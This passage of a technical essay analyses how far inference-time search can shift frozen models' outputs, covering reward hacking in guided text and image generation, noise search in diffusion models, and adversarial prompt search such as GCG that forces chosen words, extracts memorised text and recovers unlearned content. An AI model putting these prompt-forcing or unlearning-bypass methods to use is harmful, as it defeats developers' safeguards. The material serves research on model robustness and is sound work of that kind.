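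In principle, the shift that step-by-step guidance causes in the model's output can have a limit that doesn't grow with the answer's length. If the scorer gave exact values for the KL-penalised objective, and the program sampled each token in proportion to the model's probability times the value, the finished answers would follow the optimal distribution for that objective exactly. With rewards between 0 and 1, no answer could then be more than e^(1/α) times as likely as under the model alone, where α is the weight on the KL penalty. The number of steps is a problem when the scorer is wrong or when the selection rule doesn't enforce this limit, as happens when the program picks the top candidate.

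### Errors in the scorer

Scorers of unfinished text are wrong fairly often. In Mudgal and colleagues' experiments on helpful and harmless replies, the reward model for complete answers agreed with human preferences on 71% of test comparisons, while the two scorers trained to predict values agreed on about 63%. Blockwise selection still improved the replies considerably, as judged by a larger model, but less than best-of-K did. The same was true for summaries of Reddit posts. Shorter blocks generally gave a worse trade-off between quality and drift.

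Rohatgi and colleagues give an example of how small errors build up. A model writes random strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and the aim is to sample evenly from the strings without a *c*. The scorer is correct except that it overrates every partial string ending in *a* by, say, 10%. Guided sampling then picks *a* with probability 0.524 instead of 0.5. After 100 letters, the excess is about 2 *a*'s, well within normal variation. After 10,000 letters, it is 238, nearly five standard deviations, and the guided strings hardly overlap with the intended ones.

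One way to remove the extra error from judging unfinished text is to let the program either add a token or delete the last one at each step, with probabilities that depend on the scorer's ratings. If the ratings of partial text are within a constant factor of the true values and the reward for complete text is exact, the finished outputs converge to the intended distribution, but the running time grows at least with the square of the length. This method can't correct a flawed final reward, because that reward defines the intended distribution.

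For mathematical reasoning, the usual scorer is a process reward model, a network that rates each step of a solution. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses a search that keeps only the top-rated partial solution. Because the search never goes back, it must avoid a dead end at every step. If each step carries a 2% risk of picking a dead end, a 32-step solution fails 48% of the time. As with best-of-N, drawing more candidates helps but also does harm, here by giving more dead ends a chance of an unusually high rating.

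Beam search helps because it keeps several partial solutions, so it fails only if several dead ends outrank every good candidate at once. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) treats best-of-N as beam search with a single step, so the over-optimisation found in best-of-N is the mildest version of this problem. Joo and Klabjan's proof assumes that rating errors are independent, but in practice similar solutions probably share errors. Their own method relies on this. It keeps partial solutions that score well but differ from one another, so that a single scoring error is less likely to affect the whole beam. The method improved guided search by 17–35% on average without retraining, and beat the competing methods in 14 of 16 settings.

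Token-level guidance can also go wrong when w is too high. Khanov and colleagues found that, at a well-chosen w, their method raised the average reward of a Llama model with 7 billion weights by 19.6% compared with no guidance. As w increased further, the average reward fell, and so did the similarity in meaning between the reply and the prompt. They measured reward with the same reward model that guided the search, so this differs from the usual over-optimisation, in which the proxy reward keeps rising. They suspect that a high w favours tokens that score well immediately at the expense of the whole reply.

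### Inserting tokens with reward gradients

In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, Lin and Zhang intervene only where the language model's next-token probabilities have high entropy, meaning they are spread across many tokens. There, the program uses the reward model's gradient to estimate which token would raise the reward most, inserts that token and lets the model generate text until the entropy is high again. It tries several versions of each segment and keeps the one with the highest reward. At Lin and Zhang's preferred setting, inserted tokens made up about 10% of the text generated for a set of harmful requests.

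The program picks the inserted token from the whole vocabulary, so it can choose one to which the frozen model gives a low probability. Lin and Zhang intend this, because they see best-of-N's dependence on what the model would sample anyway as a weakness. The limit of K per block no longer applies, and neither does the second premise of the argument from frozen weights, because the program writes part of the output itself.

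Lin and Zhang found their method less prone to reward hacking than best-of-N, although this reasoning predicts that it should be especially prone. They tested a Llama model with 8 billion weights on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions from many subjects. As they gave best-of-N more computing time, up to N = 48, its accuracy peaked and then declined while the reward kept rising. With their own method, accuracy kept rising as they went from one to eight versions per segment, and the reward levelled off.

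They explain this by the small number of candidates, which keeps the search away from extreme rewards where errors dominate. That can't be the whole explanation, because the effect of each choice adds up over the segments. Even without inserted tokens, choosing among eight candidates at each of ten segments would have a KL limit of 12 nats, against 2.9 for best-of-48. The fact that the reward levelled off is better evidence, since it means the search had stopped raising the proxy. Whether accuracy would hold up with more than eight candidates is unknown.

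The main comparison also includes methods that guide generation without gradients. The table lists MMLU-Pro accuracy for two Llama models, the smaller of which was paired with a weaker reward model.

| Method | 8 billion weights | 3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 44.1% | 39.5% |
| Token by token (ARGS) | 51.4% | 37.3% |
| Segment by segment (CBS) | 51.2% | 41.0% |
| Best-of-64 | 52.5% | 44.2% |
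| Inserted tokens | 54.0% | 44.6% |

With the weaker pair, the model scored about two points lower with token-level guidance than with no search. The loss is small but looks real, since the standard deviations between runs were about one point. Choosing among complete answers worked better than both gradient-free methods of choosing earlier. The gradients mattered more for safety than for reasoning. On harmful requests where an attacker had already written the opening words of a compliant answer, the 8-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers 26% of the time with the full method and 38% when Lin and Zhang removed the gradients. On MMLU-Pro, removing them lowered the score by only about one point.

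### Plausible tokens in an implausible text

Most token-level methods allow a narrower set of tokens. *SyRuP* (2026), which steers models towards following their standing instructions, reranks only the model's top candidates, so it chooses among tokens "already plausible under the base model". Khanov and colleagues also restrict the choice to the top k tokens. This restriction keeps out gibberish and seems to keep the search inside the learned distribution.

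However, the filter restricts each token separately. Suppose that at each of 100 points in a text, the model gives one word a probability of 90% and another 10%, and guidance leads the program to pick the less likely word half the time. Both words pass the filter because they are the model's top two candidates. The model alone would use the less likely word about 10 times, but the guided text uses it about 50 times, a drift of 51 nats. Without guidance, the model would write a text with 50 or more of the less likely words less than once in 10²³ attempts.

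## Searching the starting noise of an image generator

An image generator starts every picture from random numbers that follow a known distribution. A search can change those numbers while the weights and the prompt stay fixed. Because the distribution is known, anyone can check whether the chosen numbers still look like ordinary random ones. That check gives a partial measure of how unusual the input is, which is hard to judge for a text model.

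### From noise to picture

To train a diffusion model, developers add random noise to pictures, and a network learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To generate a picture, a sampler starts from pure noise and removes some of the predicted noise at each of perhaps 50 steps. Some samplers add fresh noise along the way, but others are deterministic, so the prompt and the starting noise determine the picture. Flow models, which are closely related, also turn random noise into data.

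Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open model used in most of the experiments below, starts from 16,384 numbers, each drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The squared length of the vector they form is a sum of 16,384 squares that average 1 each, so the length is close to √16,384 = 128. *Beyond Dataset Distillation* (2026) gives the general version of this result. The squared length has a standard deviation of √(2 × 16,384) ≈ 181, and dividing by twice the length gives a standard deviation of about 0.7 for the length itself. Ordinary noise therefore lies in a thin shell, with 99.5% of draws having a length between 126 and 130.

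The network was almost never trained on noise outside the shell, and such noise tends to produce bad pictures. However, a vector of 16,384 ones has the right length, exactly 128, and still isn't typical noise. Its entries average 1, while the average of that many random entries has a standard deviation of only 1/128. *NoiseTilt* (2026) points out that, in general, a vector needs more than the right length to pass for noise. Neighbouring entries must also be uncorrelated.

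### Selection without gradients

Singh and colleagues give the clearest statement of the view that gradient-free methods are safer. They claim that CoDe, their sampling method, avoids reward hacking, and contrast it with fine-tuned image models, which tend to lose variety and collapse onto pictures with very high rewards. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) describes this collapse. Models fine-tuned on human-preference scores fall back on recurring styles and colours, and those fine-tuned on automatic checks of a picture's content often leave out the background.

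CoDe applies blockwise selection to denoising steps, so it searches the noise that the sampler adds as it generates the image. Because the candidates are half-finished pictures, CoDe scores an estimate of each finished picture.

Singh and colleagues tested CoDe on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 500 denoising steps. One reward favoured pictures with a small file size after JPEG compression, and it has no usable gradient. Another used a network that predicts how people will rate a picture's attractiveness. The table gives each result as a multiple of the unguided model's. CMMD measures the distance between two collections of pictures, using features that an image-recognition network extracts from them.

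| Reward | Method | Gradients | Reward | Drift (CMMD) | Match to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File size | Best-of-100 | No | 1.23 | 1.7 | 0.99 |
| File size | Choice every 5 steps (CoDe) | No | 1.65 | 32.7 | 0.95 |
| File size | Choice at every step | No | 1.83 | 61.8 | 0.88 |
| Attractiveness | Best-of-N | No | 1.10 | 6.4 | 0.99 |
| Attractiveness | CoDe | No | 1.27 | 6.6 | 0.99 |
| Attractiveness | FreeDoM | Yes | 1.29 | 22.5 | 0.95 |
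| Attractiveness | Universal Guidance | Yes | 1.30 | 65.1 | 0.86 |

The results for attractiveness support the claim, because CoDe earned nearly the same reward as the two gradient methods and stayed much closer to ordinary pictures. The results for file size count against it, because choosing at every step moved the pictures about as far as Universal Guidance did, even though none of the methods used for file size relies on gradients. Ratios for different rewards are not strictly comparable, however.

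In an appendix to the same paper, Singh and colleagues started from partly noised copies of a reference picture, chose among 20 to 100 candidates at every step and rewarded small file sizes. The resulting images did not follow the prompt and no longer resembled natural images. In a toy problem with points in a plane, choosing at every step made the samples collapse almost to a single point. Singh and colleagues attribute both results to over-optimisation and warn that alignment methods in general are prone to it.

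The CoDe paper also does not compare CoDe with a fine-tuned model, which it says was beyond its scope. Its evidence shows that CoDe often has a better trade-off between reward and drift than other methods that leave the weights alone, but not that CoDe avoids a problem fine-tuning would have at the same reward.

The theoretical limit on CoDe's drift is too high to give much reassurance. With 40 candidates at each of 100 blocks, it allows a KL divergence of up to 271 nats. The true figure is probably far lower, partly because the early choices are poorly informed, and choosing the highest-scoring candidate changes little if the scores are random. Jain, Sareen and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Tree Sampling*, tested the usual one-step estimate of the finished picture on a small model of points in a plane. The estimate was accurate near the end of denoising and essentially random near the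 start.

Poor estimates can also lead to reward hacking. *Are we really tilting?* (2026) proves that this happens with a common plug-in approximation in reward guidance, even when the target distribution is a single bell curve and the reward favours points near a chosen point.

### Following gradients through the noise

Direct noise optimisation (DNO) also keeps the weights frozen. It generates a picture, adjusts the starting noise along the reward's gradient, and repeats. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (2024), which introduced the method, identifies reward hacking on unfamiliar pictures as a critical problem and adds a penalty for improbable noise. According to *NoiseTilt*, the penalty covers the noise's spatial patterns as well as its length as a vector.

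*Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) ran Direct Noise Optimization (DNO) for up to 30 steps and found unnatural fine-grained patterns that grew as the search optimised for a higher score. It attributes these patterns to reward models being hypersensitive to this kind of fine detail.

In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) report failures of DNO that are visible in the pictures. When they prompted it for a fly and rewarded attractiveness, it produced a high-scoring picture with no fly in it. When they rewarded darkness, it produced almost entirely black pictures, one of which left out the white cat in the prompt. When they rewarded small files, the picture faded until it was nearly blank.

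Zhai and colleagues explain this with a proposition that two noises can be close together while the distributions of pictures they lead to are far apart, so limiting how far the noise moves does not limit how far the pictures move. This is correct, but sensitivity alone can't account for the black pictures, because a tiny change to the noise could just turn one ordinary cat into another. The search also has to favour the rare noises that lead to strange pictures. The paper makes a similar point elsewhere, when it presents the ability to reach rare high-reward pictures as the main advantage of noise optimisation over best-of-N.

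Zhai and colleagues' remedy, MIRA, penalises change in the pictures. At each denoising step the network computes a score vector, which points towards more probable pictures. MIRA takes a weighted sum of the squared lengths of these vectors for the original noise and another for the optimised noise. The penalty is the first sum minus the second, all multiplied by β. They derive this as an upper bound on the KL divergence between the two distributions of pictures. As they implement it, though, swapping the two noises flips the sign, so the penalty can be negative. A KL divergence is never negative, so the formula can't be an upper bound in every case. It is better to treat it as a heuristic and judge it by its results.

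Over 45 animal prompts, MIRA's pictures stayed closer than DNO's to a set of 900 ordinary Stable Diffusion pictures. The distances were 0.063 and 0.281, measured by CMMD, which is independent of the penalty. In a study with 100 participants, people preferred MIRA's pictures to DNO's in 80.3% of comparisons, even though DNO's had higher rewards. On SDXL, a larger model, MIRA's share fell to 55.75%.

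MIRA uses gradients throughout, so its results are also evidence on whether gradients cause the drift. Zhai and colleagues gave it the same running time as several gradient-free methods and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge the pictures on realism, fit to the prompt and reward. With attractiveness as the reward, MIRA beat CoDe on 25 of 45 prompts (55.6%) and best-of-50 on 24 (53.3%), margins that could easily be chance. With brightness or darkness as the reward, it won about three quarters of its comparisons with CoDe. A gradient search with a limit on its outputs thus did at least as well as these two gradient-free methods.

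*Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation* (2026) instead alters the gradient. Before each update, the method projects the gradient onto a set of vectors that resemble uncorrelated noise, though the starting noise itself doesn't have to stay in that set. The projection is meant to keep the search from drifting towards reward-hacked pictures.

### Evolving the noise, or rotating it

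Jajal, Thiruvathukal and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Evolutionary Algorithms*, guide their searches using only reward scores. One type of search mixes and mutates a population of candidates, while the other draws candidates from a bell curve and shifts the curve towards high rewards. Either type can search the noise directly or a transformation of it.

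Searching the noise directly can move it out of the shell. Jajal and colleagues typically use mutations with a standard deviation of 0.1. If every number in the noise were mutated this way in each of 15 rounds, without correction, the noise's length would grow from 128 to about 137, which is about 13 standard deviations too long. They rely on small mutations and carefully chosen starting points to prevent this.

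The alternative is to draw one noise vector z, keep it fixed and search for a matrix A, so that the model receives Az. A standard procedure, QR decomposition, turns each candidate matrix into an orthonormal one, which can rotate or reflect a vector but never changes its length, so the noise stays in the shell whatever the search does.

Jajal and colleagues justify rotating the starting noise on the grounds that Gaussian noise is equally likely to point in any direction, so a rotated draw is as typical as the original. That holds for a rotation chosen without looking at the result, but here the search picks the rotation for its reward. A rotation can turn any vector into any other vector of the same length, including one whose entries are all equal, so the method guarantees only that the noise has the right length.

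They tested both versions on DrawBench, a standard set of 200 prompts, with 15 rounds of 16 pictures. CoSyNE and PGPE are two of their evolutionary algorithms. The first column gives the best score from ImageReward, a network that is trained on human preferences and also considers the prompt. The second gives the smallest file size from a separate run that rewarded small files.

| Search | ImageReward | File size |
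|---|---|---|
| Random draws | 1.41 | 66.9 kB |
| CoSyNE, noise | 1.61 | 39.5 kB |
| CoSyNE, rotation | 1.53 | 38.7 kB |
| PGPE, noise | 1.26 | 88.3 kB |
| PGPE, rotation | 1.28 | 18.3 kB |

PGPE with rotations made by far the smallest files, but it did so by exploiting the reward. Many of its pictures were plain or nearly one colour and had nothing to do with the prompt. This happened with only 240 pictures per prompt, even though the weights were frozen, the search had no access to the reward's gradient, and the noise had the right length throughout. DNO gave similar results with the same reward.

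DNO scored only 0.71 on ImageReward in this test. This is weak evidence about gradient methods, because DNO worked on a single image and usually needs more than 100 steps. Jajal and colleagues accept that gradient methods do better given enough time.

### Limiting each step

Schweiger, Cremers and Ram (2026), in *Trust-Region Noise Search for Black-Box Alignment of Diffusion and Flow Models*, limit how far the search moves at a time. The search uses a fifth of its budget on random draws and keeps the best 15 as centres. It then tries new noises inside a box around each centre, changing a random subset of the centre's numbers. The box grows by a factor of 1.5 after three successes in a row and shrinks by the same factor after three failures. After every round, the centres move to the 15 best noises found so far.

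Boxes wider than about 1.6 produced visibly noisy pictures when most of the numbers changed, but widths of up to 6.4 still gave coherent pictures when only 5% changed. Before any rescaling, these two limits lengthen a typical vector by similar amounts, from 128 to about 141 in the first case and about 138 in the second. The method therefore allows wide boxes only when few numbers change.

These rules limit each step but not the total distance, since the centres can keep moving. Suppose the reward depends only on how far the noise extends in one direction, which for ordinary noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The best of 400 random draws will score about 3. Now suppose the search draws 20 vectors, keeps the best and then runs 19 rounds. In each round it tries 20 small random changes to the current vector, with a standard deviation of 0.1 per number, keeps the best result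 and rescales it to length 128. This also takes 400 scores and no gradients, but it reaches about 5.1. Only one random draw in five million would exceed that score, so the best of 400 draws would have at most a one in 13,000 chance of doing so. With more rounds the score would continue to rise, and every vector would still have the right length.

Real rewards are much less orderly. Schweiger and colleagues found that models trained to predict the reward from the noise did not help, because the relationship is so irregular. On DrawBench, Stable Diffusion 1.5 has an average ImageReward score of −0.16. Taking the best of 400 random draws raised it to 1.44, and trust-region search with the same number of scores raised it to 1.62. Plain best-of-N, which has a KL limit of 5 nats at N = 400, therefore achieved about nine tenths of trust-region search's improvement. Schweiger and colleagues also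 show high-scoring pictures that miss the point of the prompt, so the extra reward does not rule out hacking.

The best evidence against using gradients comes from an experiment on small molecules. A flow model was rewarded for matching three chemical properties, and the number of stable molecules was checked separately.

| Method | Distance from target properties | Stable molecules |
|---|---|---|
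| No search | 1.21 | 88.3% |
| Gradient method (OC-Flow) | 0.83 | 68.0% |
| Random draws | 0.47 | 84.2% |
| Trust-region search | 0.39 | 85.7% |

The gradient method, OC-Flow, ended further from the target and produced far more broken molecules. Schweiger and colleagues suggest that the gradients for different properties conflict and push the result away from realistic molecules. But OC-Flow also corrects the model's output at every step of generation, while the other methods change only the starting noise, so the damage could come from the gradients, the corrections or both.

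In protein design, selecting for high scores also reduced variety. Trust-region search raised the average score for short proteins from 0.05 to 0.65, but the number of distinct structural groups per successful design fell from 0.71 to 0.30. Selecting from random draws reduced it to 0.27, so this loss comes from choosing high scorers and not from moving the noise.

### What limits the drift

Gradients make it easier to find a reward's flaws, so searching without them slows some kinds of drift, but it doesn't set a limit. A gradient-free search gets one number from each picture it scores, while a gradient has 16,384 components, one for each number in the starting noise. This probably explains why DNO finds the fine-grained patterns that fool reward models. When a flaw is easy to find, as with file size, scores alone are enough. MIRA also shows that a search using gradients can stay close to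 ordinary pictures.

The amount of search matters more. Zhai and colleagues' measure of drift grew steadily as DNO took more steps. Similarly, *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* found that a KL penalty in fine-tuning mainly delayed reward hacking, and that runs with and without the penalty behaved much alike once they reached comparable rewards. If noise search works the same way, a gradient-free method that uses a few hundred scores looks safe largely because it has not yet optimised very hard. The number of scores it can safely use depends on the reward, and 240 was already too many when the reward was file size.

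Keeping the noise in the shell mainly prevents broken pictures. Even with a stricter test of whether the noise looks random, a search can still find unusual ones. Suppose that 99% of random draws pass such a test, and that one draw in a trillion leads to a picture with some unwanted feature. All of those rare draws may pass, because the test doesn't measure how many other noise vectors lead to similar pictures. A search that finds one of them has then used typical noise to produce a very rare picture.

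*Unlearning at the Starting Line* (2026) deliberately uses this gap. Its method starts with image generators that developers have trained to forget a concept, so that ordinary noise should no longer produce it. It then uses gradients to search for starting noises that bring the concept back, with a penalty that keeps the noise near its usual distribution. Finally, it trains the model on those noises to remove the concept more thoroughly.

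## Searching for a short prompt that forces a chosen word

The methods so far do not change the user's prompt. A searcher can also change the prompt, for example by placing a few extra tokens before a text and trying different ones until the frozen model continues with a chosen word. The limit on best-of-N does not apply to this search because it assumes a fixed prompt.

### A prompt typed from outside

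Suppose first that the model has to write the prompt itself. Let P(u) be the probability that it writes the text u, and P(u, then y) the probability that it writes u and continues with y. By the definition of conditional probability, the chance of y once u is in place is

P(y | u) = P(u, then y) / P(u).

The numerator is at most p, the probability that the model writes y after any text of that length, so

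P(y | u) ≤ p / P(u).

The corresponding limit for best-of-N is Np. Typing u can therefore raise the probability of y as much as drawing 1/P(u) samples could. The limit is still informative if the model would write u by itself one time in a hundred, since typing it then makes y at most 100 times as likely.

Searched prompts are far rarer than that. Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 1 in 32,000, the same as a random guess from its vocabulary. Each token then has a surprisal of ln 32,000, or about 10.4 nats. The total is 208 nats, so P(u) is about 10⁻⁹⁰. If y is a sentence of 20 ordinary tokens at 4 nats each, p is about 10⁻³⁵. The formula then gives an upper limit of 10⁵⁵ on the probability of y, which rules nothing out because no probability exceeds 1.

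These values are realistic. *Talking Nonsense* (Cherepanova and Zou, 2024) found that searched prompts had an average negative log-probability of 11.7 nats per token under Llama 2, an open model from Meta, compared with 11.6 for random tokens and 4.1 for natural prompts.

A long fluent prompt also makes the limit vacuous. At 4 nats per token, a 52-token instruction is as improbable as the 20-token string. When the limit is vacuous, this calculation doesn't rule out a prompt that produces y, but it doesn't show that one exists.

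### Prompts that another model writes

A useful limit returns if the searcher gives up the freedom to type anything. Suppose that a second language model, the proposer, writes N prompts independently and the search keeps one of them. Let Q(u) be the probability that the proposer writes u. The chance that u is among the N prompts is at most N × Q(u), so no rule for choosing between them can return u more often than that. When the frozen model then writes a fresh answer under the chosen prompt, the probability of y is at most

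N × Σ Q(u) P(y | u), summed over all prompts u.

The sum is the average probability of y over everything the proposer might write. If the proposer's prompts produce some behaviour in one of every million answers on average, keeping the best of 100 prompts can raise that rate to at most one in 10,000.

This limit is relative to the proposer's average, not the model's ordinary behaviour. If someone has told the proposer to aim for y, many of its prompts may ask for y directly, so the average can be high before any selection.

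Most searches also run in rounds, in which the proposer revises the prompt that survived the previous round. The factors from each round then multiply, as they do in block-by-block search during generation. With N candidates per round, the limit after T rounds is Nᵀ relative to a run that keeps a random candidate each time. Six rounds of ten candidates produce only 60 prompts but allow a factor of up to a million. If the proposer also receives the scores, it can use them to learn which prompts work, and the limit doesn't cover the effect of that learning.

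### Forcing the next word

Control theory is the branch of engineering that studies how far an input can steer a system, such as an aircraft under autopilot. In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) applied it to language models. Considering only meaningful sentences, they argued that a prompt can steer a well-trained model to any meaning, though with small probability. This claim is weak on its own, because a language model gives every finite text some probability. They also argued that the model can be steered to the meaning almost certainly, but this stronger claim depends on their assumptions about how a well-trained chatbot behaves.

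Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, dropped the restriction to meaningful text and tested the question experimentally. They define x₀ as a text that the searcher cannot change, u as a prompt placed in front of it, and y as the desired output. y is reachable from x₀ if some u makes the model write y next when it always picks the most probable token. The reachable set of x₀ contains all such outputs.

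Nobody can list that set for a real model, so Bhargava and colleagues define a statistical measure. A model is k-ε controllable on a collection of texts and targets if prompts of at most k tokens can reach the target in at least a fraction 1 − ε of the cases. Reaching 97% of targets with at most ten tokens corresponds to k = 10 and ε = 0.03.

The experiments used Llama-7b and the 7- and 40-billion-weight versions of Falcon, an open model family. The texts were passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the target was always a single token.

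Bhargava and colleagues first searched for prompts of one to three tokens without using gradients. They tried every token in the vocabulary, kept the one that made the target most probable, and then looked for the best token to put in front of it. If this failed, they switched to greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), with prompts of 4, 6, 8 and finally 10 tokens. GCG starts from random tokens. In each round it uses gradients to estimate which replacements would help, tests a batch of prompts that each differ from the current one in a single token, and keeps the best.

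The search ran 34 rounds of 768 variants each, which took about two minutes per prompt length on a 7-billion-weight model. If these 26,112 prompts were independent draws from a fixed proposer, selecting among them could make an outcome at most 26,112 times as likely. Because each round builds on the last, the limit is instead 768³⁴, or about 10⁹⁸, and the gradients have already tilted the candidates towards the target.

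The table gives the share of targets that the search reached with at most ten prompt tokens.

| Target | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word that really came next | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| One of the model's 75 likeliest words | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| Any token, likeliest to least likely | 46.4% | not tested | not tested |

The true next word is an easy target, since the models learned to predict such words in training. The last row is more surprising, because some tokens from the bottom of Falcon-7b's ranking moved to the top after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. Among the targets the search reached, the original rank barely predicted how long the prompt had to be. Bhargava and colleagues conclude that a low initial likelihood cannot guarantee that an output is unreachable.

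That conclusion holds, but likelihood still mattered. On the same model, the success rate was 89% for the 75 most likely words and 46% for targets spread over a vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens. This difference doesn't show up in the comparison of prompt lengths, which leaves out the failures. Targets that were already fairly likely also never needed the longest prompts.

The other 54% of targets may still have been reachable, because a failed search does not prove that no prompt exists, and 34 rounds is a short run compared with the 1,000 that Cherepanova and Zou gave GCG. In the tests with true next words, the share of targets left unreached fell roughly exponentially as the prompts grew, up to the limit of ten tokens. Bhargava and colleagues ask whether that trend continues beyond the range they studied.

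The successes also need some caution, because a word can be the model's first choice without being likely. If a prompt raised a word's probability from one in ten million to 5% and left every other word below 5%, the study would count the word as reached, although a model that samples its words would produce it only one time in twenty. That increase would still be a density ratio of 500,000, which best-of-N could not achieve with fewer than 500,000 samples.

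The experiment also covers only one token of output, which can be the whole answer to a yes-or-no question but is a small part of an essay. The score was the probability of a word the experimenters had already chosen, so the study measures how far a prompt can change the model's output but gives no evidence about whether a flawed reward would lead to harmful behaviour.

### What self-attention cannot reach

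Bhargava and colleagues also prove a limit for self-attention, the part of a language model in which tokens exchange information. For each token in the text, self-attention gives a weight to every token in view, including those of the prompt, and returns a weighted average of one vector per token in view.

Let A be the weighted average that attention returns for some position in the text when there is no prompt, and let g be the total weight of the text's tokens. A prompt of k tokens adds k vectors to the average, each with length at most C and weight at most e^α, where both limits depend on the model's frozen parameters. The prompt's share of attention, w, is therefore at most k e^α / (g + k e^α).

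Now suppose the searcher wants attention to return a particular vector Y*. The prompt has to cancel the part of A that lies at right angles to Y*. If that part has length d, the prompt's share of attention shrinks it to (1 − w)d, and the prompt can contribute at most wC against it. Putting in the largest possible w shows that no prompt of k tokens can succeed if

d > k × e^α × C / g.

The right-hand side grows in proportion to k, because each extra prompt token adds weight relative to the text. With e^α = 2, C = 1 and g = 20, it equals 0.1 × k. If the mismatch d is 0.45, no prompt of up to four tokens can force the target, but the theorem does not rule out a prompt of five. A longer text usually has a larger g, which lowers the limit and excludes more targets, although the paper's appendix reverses this effect.

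The survey *When control meets large language models* (2026) takes the theorem to show that longer prompts let attention reach more targets. But the theorem shows only that targets satisfying the inequality are unreachable. Other targets may also be unreachable for different reasons.

The theorem is of little use as a safety limit. It assumes that each prompt token attracts as much attention as the weights could allow, so the limit can be very loose. It concerns exact vectors, but any final vector that ranks the chosen word first is enough to force it, and many vectors do. A full model also has dozens of layers, with other operations between them that the theorem leaves out.

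Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that attention alone cannot always produce every output, but that it can in the arrangement used by GPT-style models, which rescale each vector to a standard size before attention and add the original vector back afterwards. An input x produces the output Y if x = Y − f(x), where f(x) is what attention adds. The rescaling keeps f(x) bounded however large x is, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such an x exists for every Y.

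Jiang and Haghtalab's result does not contradict the limit that Bhargava and colleagues prove, because that limit applies when the text is fixed and only the prompt varies, while Jiang and Haghtalab let every input vector vary. The vectors in Jiang and Haghtalab's solution need not match any tokens, and the two note that the solution's existence doesn't mean anyone can find it efficiently.

A few tokens may be unreachable for a simpler reason. A model scores each candidate token by comparing its final vector with that token's vector. If one token's vector is an average of several others, its score is the same average of their scores, so it can never be the highest. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) mentions a similar bottleneck but says models can probably predict every token in practice. If so, this bottleneck explains few of the failures on Falcon-7b.

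### From one word to whole sentences

Forcing a long output is harder, partly because the weights are frozen. With fixed weights, a model that always takes its most probable token produces one output per prompt. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are Vᵏ prompts of k tokens and Vᵐ strings of m tokens, so prompts of length k can force at most one in V^(m−k) of those strings. This limit does not rule out forcing any single word, since Falcon has about 10⁴⁸ ten-token prompts and only 65,000 tokens. It does mean that almost no random string can be forced by a prompt shorter than itself.

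In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) looked for the shortest prompt that makes a model produce an exact text. They used Pythia, a family of open research models. For 100 random strings of 3 to 17 tokens, they never found a prompt shorter than the string itself, as the counting argument predicts.

Schwarzschild and colleagues had no more success with sentences from news articles published after the models were trained. Counting alone cannot explain this, because there are enough eight-token prompts to give every ordinary 20-token sentence its own. At 4 nats per token, there are roughly 10³⁵ such sentences, while a vocabulary of 32,000 provides 10³⁶ prompts. Famous quotations were much easier, and Pythia-1.4B produced almost half of them from prompts shorter than the quotation. What a model learned in training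 therefore affects how short a prompt can be and still force a given text, which is the part of the argument from frozen weights that still holds here. A random search that uses no gradients did slightly worse than GCG but gave the same pattern.

Longer prompts can do more. Cherepanova and Zou searched for 20-token prompts that would make two chat models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, write 800 target sentences word for word. The sentences came from Wikipedia, news headlines, company emails and a set of toxic texts. Vicuna is a version of Llama trained further on user conversations.

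For targets of up to 10 tokens, the search succeeded 91% of the time on the 7-billion-weight Vicuna and 71% on the Llama model of the same size. For targets of more than 22 tokens, success fell below 20% on Vicuna and below 10% on Llama. Random strings worked less than 3% of the time. Lengthening the prompt from 20 to 30 tokens raised the Llama model's success on Wikipedia sentences from 40% to 67%, so both the prompt's length and the weights limited the results.

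These prompts are fragile. Removing or replacing one token broke more than 70% of those that had worked, and deleting the punctuation broke 97%. A developer could therefore defend against them by altering prompts slightly before passing them to the model. This fragility also means that working prompts are isolated, so random sampling would rarely find them.

Some reported successes may also be false. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) reran the code released by Schwarzschild and colleagues on eight targets with each of two Llama 2 models. In 11 of the 16 runs, the code marked a prompt as successful although the model did not write the target when it generated text normally. The code checks all the target's tokens in one pass, and tiny numerical differences between that pass and normal generation can change which token the model picks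 when two are nearly tied. Cooper and colleagues do not claim that this affected the published numbers.

They then set a more robust test, which requires the target's tokens to have a geometric mean probability of at least 90%. They found a 22-token prompt that passes this test by making Llama 2 13B write a 23-token sentence the basketball player Jalen Brunson said during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained. With this prompt, the sentence has a probability of at least 0.9²³, or about 9%. If the sentence averaged 4 nats per token without the prompt, its probability would be about 10⁻⁴⁰, so the prompt would have raised it by a factor of about 10³⁹.

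That factor is less alarming than it sounds because the prompt contains many of the sentence's own words. Asking the model in plain language to repeat the text works better. Cooper and colleagues asked the newer OLMo 2 32B Instruct to repeat 50-token passages from Wikipedia, and it copied them exactly about 70% of the time, whether or not the passage had been in its training data. With both methods, the person who wrote the prompt already had the text.

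Cherepanova and Zou took a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books and searched for prompts that would make it state each of 60 facts from them. The search succeeded for 36% of the facts, compared with 66% on the original model. The searchers again knew each target in advance, but this result is harder to dismiss because the developers had specifically tried to make this content unlikely.

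### Newer models and ordinary prompts

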